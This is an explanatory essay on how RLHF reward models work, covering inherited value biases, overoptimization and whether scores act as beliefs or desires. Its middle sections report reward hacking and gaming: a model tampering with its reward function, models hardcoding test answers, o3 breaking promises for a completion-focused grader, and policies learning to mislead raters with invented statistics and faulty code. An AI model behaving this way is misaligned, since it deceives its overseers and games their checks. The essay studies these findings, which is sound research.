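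The researchers then asked for the worst thing ever, and the ranking was not simply the reverse of the one for the best. Some tokens, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well for both questions. Nine of the ten models distinguished more finely among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones when the question was about the best thing, and five did the opposite when it was about the worst. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "worst" question, this was true of eight models even after the researchers controlled for how pleasant the words were.

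Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices about which of two things they ranked higher. On average, a model put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order as the volunteers did (chance would give 50%), and two models agreed with each other on roughly 78%. Five models put "Unconditional love" first, but another gave its top score to "Sports bra". Out of more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Universe" first and "Black people" around 200th. The models ranked them 320th and about 6,600th on average.

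The volunteers weren't the people whose choices had trained the models, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so low agreement with them doesn't show that the models were wrong about their own raters. The disagreement between models is more informative, although some of it could come from differences in their training data.

### Inherited leanings: errors or preferences?

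Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ruled out that explanation by training a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on identical comparisons with identical settings. They tracked how the models ranked two groups of words from psychology, one about agency (such as "freedom" and "success") and one about communion (such as "love" and "family"). The Llama-based model still ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based model did, and communion words lower. The gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

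Larger sets of comparisons reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. Even that many didn't close the gap between either of these models and a third built on Qwen, Alibaba's language model. The original language models had the same leaning before raters' choices had any influence on them. In those models it is a difference in prediction, with Llama giving agency words a higher probability of coming next than Gemma does when asked for the greatest thing ever.

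One reading is that the networks start with different assumptions about what people say, which distort their predictions about raters. Another is that the Llama-based model in some sense favors freedom itself. The gap between the models narrowed during training, as the Gemma-based model's scores for words like "choice" went up and so did the Llama-based model's for words like "families". This seems to support the first reading, because two forecasters who began with different assumptions would also converge as evidence came in. They would still disagree about anything the evidence didn't cover, and few comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers can have much bearing on whether "freedom" should score higher than "love". But the narrowing doesn't rule out the second reading, because tastes can converge too, as sometimes happens when people move to the same town.

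The leaning reverses when the question is about the worst thing ever, with Llama-based models ranking communion words higher than Gemma-based ones do. The bias towards common words raises scores whichever question comes first, so the leaning is different and evidently connected with what the words mean. Still, a model that wrongly predicted that raters would call freedom the greatest thing would show the same reversal as one that favored freedom.

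Researchers could learn more from a model that also receives a description of the rater. If the leaning disappeared for raters who had clearly shown that they cared more about family, it would look like an assumption about unknown people, which information can correct. If it persisted for every kind of rater despite plenty of data, that would be some evidence that the model has a preference of its own, although an error that training had failed to correct would look much the same.

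A reward model can make systematic errors without having a preference, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high doesn't prefer heavy people. To compare reward models with human raters, *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) stipulates that a model prefers whichever output it scores higher. This is a sensible way to count disagreements, but it can hide the difference between an error and a preference, since a similar definition would imply that the scale prefers whoever gets the higher reading.

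A preference in the fuller sense needs something more, such as a tendency to bring about what is preferred, unless, as some philosophers hold, representing a thing as good is enough for wanting it. The error reading currently has better support. It explains the leanings by the base models' different predictions and the limited effect of the comparisons, both of which researchers have observed. The preference reading adds a state that isn't needed to explain any of the results.

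### Verdicts in words

Some newer reward models, called generative, write a critique of two answers and then a verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, gives "Response 1 is better than Response 2" as an example of their output. On its face, this sentence is about the responses, not the raters.

Developers nevertheless often train these models by rewarding verdicts that match raters' choices. Suppose raters choose a fluent answer, B, that contains a serious factual mistake. A model that writes "B is better" is rewarded, even though the sentence is false if "better" has its usual meaning. Training on enough pairs like this would push the model towards calling whatever raters choose "better".

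The critiques give some evidence of how the models reach their verdicts. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split raters' written reasons into separate points and checked how many appeared among each model's five main reasons. The best of the 19 models reproduced only about 40% of the raters' points. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for something called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the same response as the human expert. o3's critique included three of the expert's four reasons, among them that the losing response broke the character limit and left out the name. o3-mini's critique included none of the four. It cited the winning response's emoji and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length.

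Even correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found them behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% of those from a small model built specifically for judging. They point out that a model choosing between two options can easily be right by luck, whereas bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a mathematics problem. However, both studies judge a critique by its overlap with what human raters wrote, so a model that gave good reasons the raters hadn't mentioned would also score badly.

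Some verdicts seem to represent neither quality nor raters' choices. They change when the two answers swap places, even though the order doesn't affect the quality of either answer. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a training method that takes into account both the verdict and the soundness of the critique. The method raised accuracy by up to 14.8 percentage points on a measure that requires the same verdict in both orders.

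"B is better" and "raters would choose B" mean different things, but a given model may not treat them differently. A network that outputs one number can't express the difference. Developers can ask a model that writes text which response is better and which one raters would choose. If it answered that A was better but that raters would choose B, and it was reliably right on both counts, that would be good evidence that it represented quality separately from raters' choices. Training that rewards only agreement with raters does little to develop that ability, though the underlying language model may already have it. A dog show judge can rank a poodle first without wanting one, and a model's sincere judgment that B is better likewise needn't express a desire.

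## How the scores steer the training of another model

When a reward model predicts raters' choices well enough, developers usually freeze its weights. Training then changes only the policy's weights, so a mismatch between the scores and the outputs can lead only to changes in the outputs.

### One training step

Besides the policy that writes a response and the reward model that scores it, each step uses a third network, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out. This reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. It supplies a penalty for drift, which grows as the policy becomes more likely to write the response than the reference model is. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, fold the penalty into the score:

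adjusted score = r(x) − β × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here x is the response, π(x) is the policy's current probability of writing it, π₀(x) is its probability at the start of training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

The training algorithm compares the adjusted score with the policy's typical score on that prompt. If the response scored higher than usual, the algorithm changes the weights to make the policy more likely to write it, or less likely if it scored lower. A larger difference produces a larger change.

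Suppose the policy starts out writing each of the earlier outputs, A (score 2.0) and B (score 1.0), half the time. It hasn't drifted yet, so there is no penalty, and the average score is 1.5. A is 0.5 above the average and B is 0.5 below it, so training makes A more common. The arbitrary zero doesn't affect this, because only differences between scores matter. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows, while B gets a bonus for becoming rarer. With β at 1, the two effects balance when the policy writes A 73% of the time. A's adjusted score is then 2.0 − 0.38 and B's is 1.0 + 0.62. Both equal 1.62, so training no longer favors either.

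### Where the training leads

The same balance exists for any number of outputs. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy under the penalty is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, an output's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times the exponential of its score divided by β. With only A and B, and equal starting odds, the formula gives these results:

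| β | A's odds against B | A's share | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 0.60 |

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and in this example it can't exceed 0.69, its value when the policy writes only A.

The 73% in the first row is also the share of raters that the model predicts will choose A, because both calculations use the same sigmoid function. Here, though, it describes what the policy is trained to write. If developers had frozen the scores at 2.0 and 1.0 instead of fitting them to the raters, the policy would have ended up writing A 73% of the time, although only 40 of the 100 raters chose it. Training fits the policy's outputs to the scores, whether or not the scores are right. Even when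 the scores are right, a small β exaggerates the majority's preference. If 73% of raters prefer A, a policy trained with β at 0.25 almost never writes the answer that the other 27% would choose.

The result depends on the starting probability as well as the score. If the policy had started out writing A 1% of the time, the same scores would raise its share to under 3% with β at 1, and to about 36% with β at 0.25. Without the penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring output, however rare it was at the start. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly.

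They also note that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to update beliefs on evidence. The starting policy corresponds to the prior belief, and the exponential of the score corresponds to the evidence. The same equation therefore describes both a system that pursues high scores under a penalty for moving away from the starting policy and a system that uses the scores to update its beliefs. The equation alone is not enough to classify the scores as beliefs or desires.

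Real training only approximates this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that common training algorithms optimize substitutes for the objective behind the formula. The formula is a guide to where training pushes the policy, but a given run may stop well short of that point.

### What a reward does to a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the researcher Alex Turner argues against thinking of the policy as trying to get high scores. He considers an AI that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the AI to put the trash away, such as routines for recognizing and grabbing trash, but doesn't by itself create any thought about the button. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which brings pleasure to mind, with "cognition-updater".

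Turner's essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. First, he predicts that agents trained in this way will not come to care mainly about reward. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the training step above. Second, he thinks that many researchers' habit of treating rewards as a statement of how good each outcome is is usually a mistake, because a reward's direct effect is to shape an update.

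The second claim matters for reward models because it changes the account of what a score of 2.0 does in training. In the standard procedure, the policy produces text from a prompt, and the training program then uses the score to scale a change to the policy's weights. The policy never receives the score as an input. This weakens the comparison with the shopping list, which guides the shopper because he reads "butter", understands it and looks for butter. A policy can learn to write text that scores well without representing the score, the reward model or the fact that it is in training.

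Someone could object that the optimum formula makes the scores look like a statement of how good each output is. A fully trained policy writes outputs as if it were trading score against drift, whatever goes on inside it. Turner answers arguments of this type by saying that selecting for something doesn't produce a creature that aims at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, and it produced people who care about friends and food. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with reward, such as clean floors. Both sides can be right, and neither requires the reward model to want anything, since the formula describes which outputs become common and Turner describes what training builds in the network.

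Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says he had not realized then that language models read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. But he still doesn't expect reward-seeking to arise spontaneously, and he cites an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He distinguishes such tampering from finding unintended solutions to a task, like hardcoding the answers to a test, which models do often. One commenter replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intended.

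Newer evidence favors the commenter to some extent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader (the process that scores a model's work) rewarded finishing the task at all costs, and another copy on documents in which it rewarded honesty. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

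Training can produce a policy whose behavior depends heavily on what it believes will score well. This counts against a broad reading of Turner's prediction, but not clearly against the prediction he made, which concerns systems that would take the reward even without completing the task. It doesn't contradict his account of what a reward does. Højmark and colleagues cite him for the point that a model can reliably get high reward without representing reward at all. If o3 did want a grader's approval, the desire would belong to o3 and not to the grader, which could be just a script that runs tests.

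### Overoptimization

Training a model hard on a score can keep raising the score while the quality it was meant to predict falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A small example shows how it follows from the optimum formula. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) imagines a prompt with three possible answers. The starting policy writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third only 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If only the third answer has that feature, and has it in full, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. On nearly everything the starting policy writes, the scores are a good guide, since they put the first answer above the second. But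 as β shrinks, the policy changes like this:

| β | Third answer's share | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly shifts the policy from the second answer to the first, and quality rises. Then the policy shifts toward the third answer. The score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would think the policy was steadily improving.

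Stiennon and colleagues had seen a rise and fall of this kind with human raters, but measuring it carefully takes more human judgments than most researchers can pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, which they called gold, as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and checked the gold scores of the results.

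They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no training of the policy at all. In both cases the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the drift, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

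reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the one that sets the penalty for drift.) Roughly, a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b reflects how strongly the proxy's flaws then reduce it. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of about 150 responses. It returns to zero at d = 4, where the highest-scoring of about 24 million responses is no better than one picked at random. The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

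Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy did little better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same amount of drift as a smaller policy's. The penalty for drift worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy drifted but did not improve the gold score at a given amount of drift. The researchers warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

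Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise that varied just as much, and both followed bell curves, an output the proxy scored 2 points above average would have a gold score 1 point above average, on average. Optimizing would then give half the apparent improvement, but it wouldn't make outputs worse on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps.

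Two facts make it less plausible that the fall comes from a reward model satisfying its own desires at the raters' expense. Best-of-n sampling produces the same pattern just by sorting a list. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train no separate reward model. All these cases involve hard selection on an imperfect measure.

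### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies examined which reward model errors harm training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) introduced errors into chosen parts of a perfect score. Reversing the order of the best outputs did little harm while drift was small, but as drift grew, the policy's win rate collapsed. A reward model that ranked the best outputs correctly was good enough to guide training, even if it misjudged others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) more generally disputes the assumption, which underlies accuracy and other common measures of reward models, that every error is harmful.

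Which outputs a reward model misjudges also determines whether training helps even at first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out a small example exactly. If the reward model overrates rare, poor outputs, true quality follows the familiar curve, rising from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falling to 0.40. If it instead overrates a bad output that the policy already writes often, quality falls from the start.

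Because the optimum formula contains an exponential, a reward model's errors matter more as the penalty for drift weakens. If the reward model overrates an output by 1.0, the error multiplies that output's odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of a proxy's errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

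Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the amount of comparison data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable improvement ∝ √(min(ln M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random outputs is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average. Drift of K allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of e^K outputs. But M comparisons can cover at most 2M outputs, and picking the best outputs reliably requires information about them. The tighter of these two limits determines how far quality can improve.

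Their proof assumes that the quality of one output gives no information about another's, whereas real reward models depend on generalizing between similar outputs, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the proof. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root once the researchers made the labels noisy. The data therefore strongly support slow growth, but its exact form is less certain, although the square root fit better for the larger proxies.

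If the rule is right, adding comparisons permits very little extra optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The permitted drift should grow in step with ln M, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more drift.

All these measurements use a model or an invented quality score in place of people. They include the gap between a reward model and its labels but leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues say of their own work.

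### How a gap between scores and raters can close

Suppose a reward model scores padded answers above concise ones, but raters prefer the concise ones. The scores and the raters' preferences could agree again if developers retrained the reward model, if the policy produced different outputs, or if the raters came to like padding.

The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the policy's outputs. Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the effect of covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a retrained reward model for each. The final gold score rises by b × d × ln k. The gain comes entirely from undoing the damage that b measures, and the ordinary shortfall from noise remains. This result has not come from an experiment, and it assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round.

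*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested this, with less encouraging results. It used a stronger model as the expert and repeatedly retrained a reward model to predict the expert's scores. Each retraining brought the reward model's scores back into line with the expert's, but the policy overoptimized against the updated model within 200 training steps. Retraining corrects the scores on the policy's current outputs, but those outputs soon change. Reward models that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted overoptimization better.

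The gap can also shrink when the outputs change and the score for each output stays the same. If the policy stopped writing padded answers, the scores would no longer differ from the raters' judgments in practice, though the score for padding would be as wrong as before. The penalty for drift helps in this way. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, where the scores are more reliable. Without the penalty, training on frozen scores tends to widen the gap because it pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

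The remaining possibility is that people's judgments move towards the scores. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks. In one, a model had to answer a question about a long passage and argue for its answer. In the other, it had to write a program. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each, and paid them more for being right. They compared models before and after training, on three different rewards:

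| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing statistics, and at writing faulty programs that passed the few tests people thought to try. People spent as long on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they weren't being lazy.

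Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models were given no passage at all. A policy can't learn to answer correctly when the necessary text is missing, and without the passage a reward model can only reward answers for sounding right. When they reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setting it had stayed near 50%, about what guessing would achieve.

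The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. When they reintroduced the problems of missing information but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed low, but the score and the truth didn't move in opposite directions. The choice of model therefore also played some part. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training, with adequate information, produces such policies.

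It's also doubtful whether the raters in that study changed. No one judged the same question twice. Perhaps these people would always have believed an argument with invented statistics, and the policy began to write such arguments. In that case, what changed was the outputs, which became ones that the reward model and the raters misjudge in the same way. To show that the raters themselves changed, researchers would have to give the same people the same outputs before and after they had used a trained model for some time, and find that their choices had shifted towards the reward model's scores.

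## Which side should give way when scores and raters disagree

A gap between a reward model's scores and raters' choices can close in several ways, but perhaps only one of them corrects a mistake. Suppose training has taught a policy to pad its answers, so it writes six paragraphs on how to descale a kettle when two sentences would do. The reward model gives the padded answer 3.0 and a concise one 1.0, which predicts that 88% of raters will choose the padded one. Developers then ask 100 raters, and only 20 choose it.

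Suppose a reward model gives padded answers high scores and the policy learns to write them, but raters dislike padding. If the high score is a belief about what raters prefer, it is false. If it is a desire about what the policy writes, it is satisfied, because the policy is writing padded answers. If it is a desire that raters like padding, it is unsatisfied.

| What the high score might be | In this case it is | What should give way |
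|---|---|---|
| A belief that raters prefer the padded answer | False | The score |
| A desire that the policy write the padded answer | Satisfied | Nothing |
| A desire that raters prefer the padded answer | Unsatisfied | The raters |

We can't use the words "false" and "satisfied" to decide which row is right, because anyone who uses one of them has already chosen a row. *Against representations with two directions of fit* considers whether terms for success could define the two directions and finds no pair that works. Searle, for instance, says that both beliefs and desires have conditions of satisfaction, and a prophecy can be fulfilled even though it belongs with beliefs. Philosophers have therefore looked for tests based on what happens, or ought to happen, when a state and the world don't match.

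### What yields and what persists

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, proposed the best-known test for telling beliefs from desires. He needed one because he was defending the view, named after David Hume, that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. When a person perceives that p is not the case, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence", while a desire that p tends to persist and disposes the person to bring p about.

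Frost points out that Smith's account contains three tendencies, although it is supposed to describe two opposite directions. A belief has to yield to contrary perceptions, while a desire has to persist in spite of them and also move its owner to act. It matters that Smith requires both of a desire, because a reward model can persist without moving anything.

While developers are fitting the reward model, its scores change to match the raters' choices. Only 20% of raters chose the padded answer, so the loss pushes the gap between the scores down from 2.0 to about −1.4, which puts the concise answer ahead. If developers freeze the weights before this change, the gap stays at 2.0 whatever raters choose. A printed map also keeps showing a bridge after the bridge has collapsed, but it does nothing to get the bridge rebuilt. A frozen reward model likewise does nothing by itself to make raters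 like padding, so on Smith's test, keeping the same scores isn't enough for it to have a desire.

The frozen model doesn't obviously fail the test for belief, either. It never receives the raters' verdict, so it hasn't persisted despite a contrary perception. Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, considers a defense of Smith that would help here. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it doesn't dissolve in saturated water, and a state might likewise tend to yield even when something prevents it from yielding. Freezing the weights could prevent it in this case. But this reply makes the tendency rather easy to have, since every supervised learner would have it.

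A more demanding test would give the evidence to the frozen network, by adding a sentence to the prompt reporting that 80 of 100 raters had preferred the concise answer. If the padded answer's score fell, something in the network would have responded to the evidence without any change to its weights. Developers would also have to try a similar report about an unrelated answer, in case any mention of dissatisfied raters lowers the score of whatever follows.

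The desire reading looks stronger if p is "the policy writes padded answers", because p is false before training, the score persists, and the policy changes until p is true. But Smith's test concerns what a state disposes its *owner* to do, and here a training program that developers wrote makes the change. Causing something also does not amount to having a direction of fit towards it. *Against representations with two directions of fit* describes a community in which squirrel pelts are money partly because people believe they are. The belief helps to make itself true, but it is still a belief. Frost also mentions the belief that one is a failure, which can reliably help to bring failure about.

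### Stubborn beliefs and fair-weather fans

Smith's critics have found beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, as well as desires that give way to it. Law describes someone who believes that he is about to fall from a high place although he can see that his support is solid. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) imagine Fred, who remains sure that it won't rain as enormous black clouds approach. Fred stubbornly believes that the weather will be dry, rather than merely wishing for it.

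For desire, Law cites a finding by the economist Amartya Sen that Indian women rated their health better than men did, though the women were no healthier. Sen suggests that the women knew health care was harder for them to get, and their preferences had adapted. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, who supports the San Francisco 49ers until they start losing. Her desire that they do well disappears when she perceives that they aren't doing well.

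Sue is a serious problem for inferring from the fitting stage that a reward model has beliefs about raters. Her loyalties follow the results as closely as the network's scores follow raters' choices. Sobel and Copp argue that even if all she wants is to be on the winning side, she can satisfy that desire only by forming a real desire that some particular team win. A network could similarly come to agree with raters by acquiring their tastes, and its scores would change during fitting exactly as they would if it were learning to predict their choices.

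Fred's case, however, is a reason not to infer that reward models have desires just because some of their leanings persist, such as those Christian and colleagues traced back to the original language models.

Sobel and Copp's main objection is that Smith's test is either circular or wrong. Someone who perceives *that* the road is wet already believes it, so a test that mentions such a perception uses the notion of belief to explain belief. If the perception is only an appearance, the test gives the wrong results, because an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road doesn't tend to conclude that the road is wet. They also consider limiting the test to perceptions that the person takes as evidence, but this is circular too, because taking something as evidence is itself a belief.

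This objection doesn't much weaken the case for reward models. During fitting, the scores give way to recorded choices, and a line in a data file can be described without mentioning anyone's beliefs. The objection does weaken the comparison with people, because the network's scores may give way more readily than a sensible person's beliefs would. Law draws two lines on a blackboard, measures them to confirm they are equal, and adds arrowheads that make one look longer. He rightly goes on believing that they are equal. But if a rater clicks on the wrong answer by accident, the loss pushes the scores towards that click as hard as towards any other, and only other data can outweigh it. Developers do most of the judging of evidence before training, as Wang and colleagues did when they dropped outlying ratings.

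### What engineers correct

Other philosophers ask what ought to change. Anscombe asks where the mistake lies, and Platts says that false beliefs should be discarded but unfulfilled desires need not be. Neither the network nor the raters can be held responsible for the scores, so the natural evidence is what engineers do when they discover the padding. They usually collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model, so they are treating its score as the mistake.

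*Against representations with two directions of fit* observes that there is a right and a wrong way to remove a mismatch. If the detective's record lists bananas and the shopper has none, the detective could make the record accurate by slipping bananas into the basket, but that isn't his job. Similarly, a developer could raise a reward model's measured accuracy by instructing raters to favor long answers just so that they would agree with the model. Colleagues would rightly regard this as cheating because it spoils the test.

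Engineers sometimes correct the labels. If they find that the raters skimmed the answers, they may ask more careful people to judge them again. This doesn't turn the score into a desire that raters ought to satisfy. As Law says, we should revise even a belief to fit a perception only if we have no independent reason to doubt the perception. We have such a reason to doubt a careless rating, much as we do with the apparent puddle on the road.

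Policy training provides stronger counter-evidence, because it changes the policy many times between retrainings of the reward model. Someone who only counted corrections would conclude that engineers treat scores like a shopping list, as something the policy's outputs should be changed to match.

The count is misleading because the two kinds of correction, changing the policy to fit the scores and changing the scores to fit the raters, are not independent. A captain who sees a reef on her chart turns the ship and leaves the chart alone, but the chart is still a description. She acts on it because she wants to avoid reefs and believes it is accurate. If a survey showed no reef, she would correct the chart and stop steering around that spot. Similarly, engineers who want to please raters have a reason to change the policy only while they trust the scores to predict what raters like. A shopper,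 by contrast, can have a reason to follow a shopping list even if it predicts nothing. When a padded answer scores well but raters dislike it, policy training has nothing to correct. The fault appears only when someone asks the raters, and engineers then change the score.

A company could instead use the score as a standard for the policy to meet, much as a speed limit sets a standard for drivers. For example, it might learn that raters dislike padding but keep the high score for padded answers because its managers think thorough answers suit the brand. Disagreement from raters would then no longer count against the score, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

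### Reasons for whom?

Some normative accounts look at the reasons a state gives to whoever has it, so they don't rely on other people's habits. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that direction of fit must be understood normatively. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes his definition of a desire that P as a state that gives you "a subjective reason to make P the case" if P is not the case. Zangwill, in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, likewise holds that attitudes such as belief and desire have normative properties essentially. Sobel and Copp report Zangwill's 1998 test, on which a state is a belief that p only if a perceptual experience that p would rationalize it, and a desire that p only if it would *by itself* rationalize an intention to bring p about.

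A high score for the padded answer can give engineers a reason to make the policy write it, but only if they want to please raters and trust the reward model. An engineer who learns that 80 of 100 raters prefer the concise answer loses that reason, even though the score hasn't changed. So the score doesn't function as one of the engineers' desires. It doesn't obviously give the network a reason either, since a network that only returns a number has no evident intentions for a reason to support.

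Treating scores as beliefs fits Zangwill's test better, though only by analogy. Engineers can cite raters' choices to justify a score, but that justification is the engineers' own, and the network doesn't have to appreciate it.

Sobel and Copp doubt that norms could make a state a belief. In their view, a belief ought to respond to evidence *because* it is a belief, just as murder is wrong because of other facts about the killing. Their point is especially strong for software, because it can be copied. Suppose two companies have identical copies of the reward model. One would retrain its copy if raters disagreed with it, and the other would keep its copy unchanged as the company's standard. If the companies' practices determined which states the networks had, one network would have a belief and the other would not, even though their weights were identical.

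A defender of the normative view can reply that the view concerns the norms of rationality that bind a thinker, and that company policy is irrelevant to those norms. This is a good reply, but if it is right, the fact that engineers retrain reward models is no longer evidence that the models have beliefs. Retraining shows only that engineers use the scores as predictions.

Lloyd Humberstone's 1992 account leads to the same difficulty. As Frost explains it, Humberstone held that the norm comes from a person's own further intentions. Believing that p involves intending not to believe it if it is false, and wanting p involves intending that p come about, given that one wants it. Frost objects that this explains belief through intention, which already has the same direction of fit as desire, and that people can have desires they feel alienated from and don't intend to fulfill. The circularity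 is harmless when the account describes engineers, who plainly intend that the model not score padding highly if raters dislike it. But applied to the network's own states, the account would require a reward model to have intentions about its own scores before it could have any beliefs.

### Two directions that don't mirror each other

Frost's deeper objection is that belief and desire are not symmetrical. We can readily say that every belief ought to fit the world, but hardly anyone would say that the world ought to fit every desire, such as a desire to commit murder out of curiosity. Some intentions also leave nothing to assess. Frost borrows Anscombe's example of a man who wants to buy shark-fishing tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. When a belief is false, the belief itself is at fault, but this man never begins to make a purchase, so there is no purchase that could fail to be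 as it should.

A reward model that nobody has used to train a policy already makes predictions, and raters can prove them wrong. But no output yet falls short of its scores the way a basket falls short of a shopping list, because nobody is trying to produce outputs that score well. The scores become directive when someone connects the model to a policy. This is a reason not to give the predictive and directive readings equal weight from the start.

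Frost would drop direction of fit and keep Anscombe's contrast between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance. The padded answer involves something like a mistake in judgment, because the score mispredicts what raters prefer, and something like a mistake in performance, because the engineers meant to build a policy that people would like and built one that they don't. The engineers failed to do what they intended, whether or not the score is a desire. Anscombe's contrast avoids most of the objections to direction of fit because it doesn't require belief and desire to be opposites.

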